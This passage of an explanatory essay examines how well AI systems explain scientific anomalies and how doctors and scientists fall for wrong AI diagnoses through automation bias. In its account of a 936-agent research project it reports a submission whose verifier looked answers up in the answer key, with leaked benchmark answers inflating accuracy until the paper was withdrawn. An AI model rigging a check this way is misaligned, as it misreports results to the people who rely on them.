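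The system's top-ranked hypothesis was that these elements take tails from many kinds of phage. The elements make their own protein shells but no tails, and a shell needs a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject its DNA. A tail from a different phage can let the element enter a different bacterial species. The co-scientist took two days to reach this hypothesis, which Penadés's team had already arrived at after years of work and confirmed in experiments.

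The explanation was correct, but the team had already published part of it in a 2023 paper, which showed that these elements steal phage tails. The co-scientist had access to that paper, as *New Scientist* pointed out in March 2025. Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together. The system still had to infer that tails from phages of other species would solve the puzzle. That is useful abduction, but a much smaller step than coming up with the idea of stolen tails. Running the system again without the 2023 paper would have shown how much the explanation depended on it.

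A case that OpenAI published in November 2025 raises a similar doubt. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz had exposed human T cells, a type of immune cell, to a modified sugar called 2-deoxyglucose. The cells shifted toward a type that promotes inflammation, and his team had spent months trying to explain why. The obvious explanation was lack of energy, because 2-deoxyglucose blocks the breakdown of ordinary sugar. GPT-5 received an unpublished chart and within minutes suggested that 2-deoxyglucose was instead disrupting the attachment of sugar chains to proteins, which the cells need to receive certain signals.

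GPT-5 also suggested adding mannose, another sugar. Mannose can restore the sugar chains but does not remove the block on energy production, so the cells should recover only if the chains are the problem. According to OpenAI, the result supported GPT-5's explanation.

GPT-5 could not have read the unpublished result, but it didn't have to invent the mechanism, because biochemists had known for decades that 2-deoxyglucose interferes with sugar chains and that mannose counteracts this. The model connected that knowledge to an observation that specialists had failed to connect it to. A person had selected the chart and recognized that it was worth explaining. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many other puzzling charts scientists showed the model without getting a useful answer, so the case is good evidence that the model can explain an anomaly but doesn't show how reliably it does so.

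### A repeating pattern without a known function

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a finding in which detection was entirely separate from explanation. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduces the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), a system of 950 Claude agents searched libraries of DNA sequences for 21 hours. It found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme occurs in viruses that infect bacteria.

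Anthropic compares the pattern to CRISPR, the bacterial system that became the basis of a gene-editing method, but says the pattern's function is unknown. The comparison therefore describes what the pattern looks like and doesn't explain why it is there.

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. MIT Technology Review reports that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The novelty of the pattern is also disputed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a biologist in Copenhagen says that he and his colleagues had already spent four years working on these enzymes.

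The history of CRISPR supports the objection. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in a bacterium in 1987 but could not say what they were for. In 2005, several teams found that the segments between the repeats matched DNA from viruses, which suggested that bacteria were storing a record of past infections. Two years later, researchers at the food company Danisco showed that adding a matching segment made a bacterium resistant to a virus and that removing it took the resistance away. Explaining the repeats took twenty years and required experiments on living bacteria.

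The same history also supports a defense of Anthropic's agents. Nobody could have explained CRISPR without first noticing the repeats, and a system that picks out promising patterns from millions of sequences saves biologists a lot of searching. Since the agents proposed no function that experiments have confirmed or refuted, the case counts as a detection and isn't evidence either way about how well such systems explain what they find.

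### A preprint server for 936 agents

Publication bias would matter less if researchers released every investigation, and one study from November 2026 came close to doing so. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the project, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories did research, mostly on small language models, and posted their papers to a shared server. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Their papers, data, code, reviews and conversations are public, including the failures.

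In one case, a model's self-improvement appeared to collapse, and agents plotted the drop as a finding. The drop was caused by thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when a user sends too many requests. The agents had detected a real change in their data but attributed it to the model instead of the infrastructure. They would have found the cause by reading the raw responses.

Agents also explained an anomaly correctly. One agent acting as a journal editor read the code behind three submissions and found that it didn't support the claim in any of them. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Less than two minutes after the editor issued a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent and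 the result was no longer statistically significant.

The agents in that case could read and run the code. Referees that saw only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their criticism hardly distinguished flawed papers from sound ones. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. These tests overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 minor ones.

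The agents' most common error of interpretation was to treat a result that was not statistically significant as proof that there was no effect. They did so in 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported such a result. Suppose a change to a program raises accuracy by 3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2 to 8. These data are compatible with no effect, but also with a gain of 8 points, so they don't establish that the change had no effect.

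Human scientists make this mistake too. In 2019, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane reported in *Nature* that about half of 791 journal articles had wrongly taken a nonsignificant result to mean no effect. The two figures are based on different samples and definitions, but they give little reason to think that agents are far worse than people in this respect.

Maier also reports a blinded comparison in which two Gemini models rated the agents' papers well above matched human preprints for how carefully they stated their claims. This seems to conflict with the 68 percent figure and with the agents' own journal, which flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. The Gemini judges also saw only the text, which the referees' record shows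 can reveal little on its own.

### How physicists have misexplained anomalies

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos traveled 730 kilometers through the Earth, from CERN near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was very unlikely to explain the gap.

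The team had searched for an error for months and not found one. In its paper, it declined to offer a theoretical explanation and invited other physicists to examine the result. But theorists proposed many mechanisms that would let neutrinos travel faster than light.

Early in 2012, the team found that an optical-fiber cable was not fully plugged in. The cable carried the time from a satellite receiver to the detector's clock. The loose connection delayed the signal, so the clock ran behind and recorded arrivals about 73 nanoseconds too early. A second fault, in an oscillator, had shifted the times by about 15 nanoseconds the other way. Together, the two faults account for 58 of the 60 nanoseconds.

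A further test to distinguish between the explanations used cosmic-ray muons that had crossed both OPERA and a neighboring detector with its own clock. A fault in OPERA's clock would make these muons appear early in OPERA too, while faster-than-light neutrinos would not affect them. Old records showed that the muons had appeared about 73 nanoseconds early during the period in question. Another detector in the same laboratory then timed the neutrinos and found no sign that they traveled faster than light.

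OPERA's physicists reported an anomaly they couldn't explain without proposing a cause. The agents in the preprint project didn't show that restraint with their rate-limit errors, and neither did the physicists behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole. In March 2014, the BICEP2 team reported a swirling pattern in the polarization of the oldest light in the universe and attributed it to gravitational waves from the first instant after the Big Bang. Newspapers around the world covered the discovery.

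Dust in our own galaxy can produce the same pattern. Dust shines more brightly at higher frequencies, so observing at several frequencies can help distinguish it from gravitational waves, but BICEP2 had observed at only one. The team had considered dust and judged from the limited maps available that there was too little to explain the signal. The Planck satellite had measured the same patch of sky at higher frequencies, and in early 2015 the two teams combined their data. Dust accounted for most of the signal, and the rest was too weak to be evidence of gravitational waves.

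## What people do with a wrong explanation

The harm from a wrong explanation depends largely on whether the person who receives it accepts it. Other astronomers corrected BICEP2's explanation within a year because they had data to check it against. But the retailer's manager, who reads that customers are buying less, may cancel next month's orders without checking.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as the manager does by canceling the orders, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The bias may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians'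 accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

### A correct alarm with a wrong diagnosis

A correct alarm could make a wrong explanation more believable. A manager who checks the total and finds it low, as the agent reported, may conclude that the agent is competent. That inference is weak if detection is easy. Suppose the manager thinks the agent is equally likely to be a good diagnostician, which identifies 80 percent of causes correctly, or a poor one, which identifies 30 percent. Good diagnosticians detect 95 percent of anomalies and poor ones detect 90 percent. After one correct alarm, the probability that the agent is good is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 0.51. The chance that its explanation is right rises only from 55 to about 56 percent.

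No experiment seems to have tested directly whether people give such alarms too much credit, which would require showing people the same wrong diagnosis with and without a correct alarm from the same system. The closest study is *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), in which engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something failed, a diagnostic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

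On the last of 14 faults, the alarm was correct but the diagnosis was wrong, and 74 percent of the 23 students ordered the wrong repair. They had some reason to trust the aid, since all of the about twenty diagnoses it had already given them were right. On the first nine faults, the students who later caught the mistake had looked at 89 percent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had called up every reading they needed to refute the diagnosis.

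The experiment also gives some evidence that people's trust in alarms does not carry over to diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid had failed to report two of the ten faults in training. These students then monitored the system more closely when there was no alarm, and only 18 percent of them overlooked the first unreported fault in the test, compared with 80 percent of the others. Yet they checked diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and followed the wrong one about as often. With only about a dozen students in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

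Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three reasons people follow a wrong diagnosis. Some don't check all the relevant information, some see the contradiction but decide to believe the machine, and some look at the contradictory reading but don't register it. A reminder to check would help only the first group, because the other two have already looked.

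### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment on automation bias measured how radiologists respond to wrong classifications, not to wrong explanations of a cause. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine the next step, such as a biopsy. A purported AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave it credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

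| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

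The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so the drop from 79.7 to 19.8 percent includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The figures show that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but are a poor estimate of the effect in a real screening program.

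### How often the advice has to be right

To work out whether advice helps on balance, one needs to know how well people do alone, with right advice and with wrong advice. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 percent of cases correctly alone, 90 percent when the AI is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the doctor's accuracy with its help is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p),

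which is above 0.7 only if

p > (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 2/3.

This doctor loses 40 points with a wrong suggestion and gains 20 with a right one, so the AI helps overall only if it is right more than twice as often as it is wrong.

| AI is right | Doctor's accuracy with AI | Change from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| 67% | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 78% | +8 points |
| 95% | 87% | +17 points |

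In the 40 later mammograms, 70 percent of the suggestions were right. At the accuracy levels Dratsch and colleagues measured, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62 percent of such a set correctly and very experienced ones about 71 percent. The suggestions would have helped only radiologists who do worse than this without them.

The doctor's accuracy with wrong advice may also fall as the AI improves. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about prescribing errors, highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. Suppose the AI in the example is right 95 percent of the time and the doctor stops checking it, so every wrong suggestion leads to a wrong diagnosis. The doctor still gets 85.5 percent right overall, far more than alone.

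The formula also assumes that the doctor working alone would be equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A rheumatology trial shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

### Trials with language models

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three written cases. Half diagnosed them using only ordinary resources such as websites. The other half did the same, then consulted ChatGPT-4o, since replaced by newer models, and could change their answers. Students who consulted the model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for the control group and 71.6 percent for the model itself.

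| Case | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of blood vessels | 0% | 85% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 56% | 53% |
| Lupus | 41% | 94% |

(For lupus, the paper prints the overall figures again. The values in the table follow from its totals.)

Of the model's 29 wrong diagnoses, 28 concerned the patient with rheumatoid arthritis, the case students found easiest on their own. She was 20, and the model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before age 16. Before they consulted the model, 73.5 percent of the students had the right diagnosis and one had chosen the juvenile form. Afterward, 52.9 percent were right and 38.2 percent chose the juvenile form. Two students asked the model about the age limit and kept their correct answer.

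The model's wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy on the one case where wrong advice was common. Across all three cases, however, the students were right 48 percent of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 32.4 percent for the control group, so the break-even formula would imply that even a model that is always wrong helps.

The students' confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10 after they used the model. Before using it, more confident students were right more often, but Roemer and colleagues found no such relation afterward.

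In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians diagnose five cases each. The physicians first saw only the patient's record, then a list of ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, then the model's reasoning. The model's output made physicians with less experience of these diseases significantly more accurate but didn't significantly help specialists. When the list didn't contain the right disease, making it what van Fraassen called a bad lot, physicians often failed to improve or got worse.

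Models tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of case, so comparing cases with right and wrong advice mixes the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the case. Experimenters can avoid this by planting errors in advice on the same cases, much as they plant faults in software. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from August 2025, did this with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received unmodified suggestions from a language model, while the other received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the model. According to Sánchez, those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately. The course therefore didn't make them immune to bad advice. It may still have reduced the effect, but the trial included no untrained physicians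 for comparison.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated study with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level, while right advice increased the probability of a correct decision by a factor of ten. The paper probably means the odds, since a probability above 10 percent can't grow tenfold. For someone who is right half of the time, ten times the odds would mean an accuracy of 91 percent.

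Trials with unaltered advice have had mixed results. In one that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76 percent on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians must have failed to use much of its good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports a later randomized trial in which physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

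The evidence of benefit is stronger for detection. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8 percent of patients when software marked possible growths, compared with 40.4 percent without it. Sánchez suggests that people can easily check a mark by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. This would explain why a wrong cause is harder to catch than a false alarm, but none of these trials tested the idea.

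Detection software can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, the typical reader found 71 percent of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39 percent when using an AI system that had missed them.

### Explanations and citations

A detailed justification could make a wrong diagnosis easier to catch, because the reader can check each step, or it could make the diagnosis more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of GPT-4 output with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others received a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

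| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

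Part of the gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all formats or wrong in all of them, but this also removed many of the cases in which the format could have mattered. In another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage.

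The 80 percent figure for the list is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a list looks as though someone has already considered the alternatives. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the three percentages are based on different cases. They also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without advice.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites its sources. The 46 physicians each answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23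 right answers to wrong ones, so CORA helped on balance unless a new error does almost five times as much harm as a correction does good.

Whether a physician gave in to wrong advice depended strongly on the citations.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
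| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

It was reasonable to take citations into account. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most physicians who rated the sources found support for its answer, and on 65.8 percent of the others. But by those percentages, 11 of the 24 questions it got wrong had a citation that seemed to support the wrong answer. The citations may not have caused all of the difference in the table, because a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it.

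### Scientists and engineers

Researchers have studied scientists and engineers much less than doctors. The participants in the life-support experiments were engineering students with a few hours of training on an unfamiliar simulation. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study of professional pilots. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or its tail, and the two conditions call for different responses. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the diagnosis was right. When it was wrong, the pilots made worse decisions than they did with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behavior that the diagnosis didn't fit. The aid that also recommended a response did more harm when it was wrong.

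For scientists, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a spring 2026 exercise in which ten teams of University of Washington students used AutoDiscovery, Ai2's own agent. AutoDiscovery proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them, and ranks the results by how far they depart from its model's predictions. The ranking therefore favors anomalies, and the students had to decide whether each was a discovery, a coincidence or a problem with the data.

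In one team's study of how lithium batteries age, AutoDiscovery found that periodic tests of a battery's health may speed up its decline. The finding rests on a correlation, which could also arise if, for example, engineers test batteries more often when they suspect a problem. To find out, someone would have to put identical batteries through the same use and vary only how often they are tested. Another team, working with six million polymer simulations, found an apparent exception to an old rule about two methods of estimating an atom's charge. The team traced the rule to the original paper but found no published explanation for the exception, so it remains unexplained.

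A third team wanted to know where to insert a light-sensitive segment into a protein. AutoDiscovery found that successful insertions were attached at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. The students found that this held for every design they had tested in the laboratory. It also agreed with an established principle of how proteins bind.

A team of students ran AutoDiscovery on 24,000 simulated reactor configurations and got almost nothing useful. About half of the hypotheses were illogical, and the students pursued none of them. They blamed the simulated data, because AutoDiscovery scores surprise against real-world measurements. It produced about 15 promising leads from a set of real measurements, which fits their explanation, though the two datasets probably differed in other ways.

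These students rejected bad hypotheses, but their task was to scrutinize the tool, and Ai2 chose which four projects to describe. Nobody counted how many wrong explanations they accepted. A controlled study would give scientists real anomalies with known causes, plant errors in some of the agent's explanations, and measure how often the scientists act on the wrong ones.

### Safeguards

A common recommendation is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The safeguard is far from complete. Chanda's physicians all wrote down their own answers first, but when CORA contradicted a right answer with a wrong one, they still gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases.

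The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also began by estimating on their own what share of the cells in a sample were tumor cells, with 25 percent as the critical threshold. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 wrong judgments and made 38 correct ones wrong. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7 percent (38 ÷ 560), but this counts every assessment, including those where the AI was right. The rate must have been higher among cases where the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger. None of these results measures the benefit of deciding first, because everyone did so.

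Warnings about particular answers improved physicians' scores in one study. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

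The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to recognize. When a mistake isn't planted, other models may make it too, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer. Schwartz, for example, found that three models missed the same terms in his calculation.

Showing rival causes has the least encouraging result, since the radiologists who saw five diagnoses followed wrong ones most often. Showing what would refute an explanation might work better, but no trial seems to have measured its effect. For example, the retailer's agent could point out that a fall in demand should show up at most of the shops, which the manager could check within a minute. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving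 the problem alone. The two rheumatology students who asked about the age limit made this kind of check. Showing what would refute an explanation wouldn't help people who look at the contradictory evidence without taking it in, and an agent with a wrong explanation might propose a test that the explanation would pass.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts and novices alike. But some kinds of training may reduce it. In an earlier life-support experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that errors could occur.

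Knowledge of the subject may also help. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* reports a study of wound diagnosis with 210 participants. Physicians and people with certified training in wound care agreed less often with wrong AI recommendations. The researchers didn't assign anyone to the training, so people who chose it may have differed in other ways.
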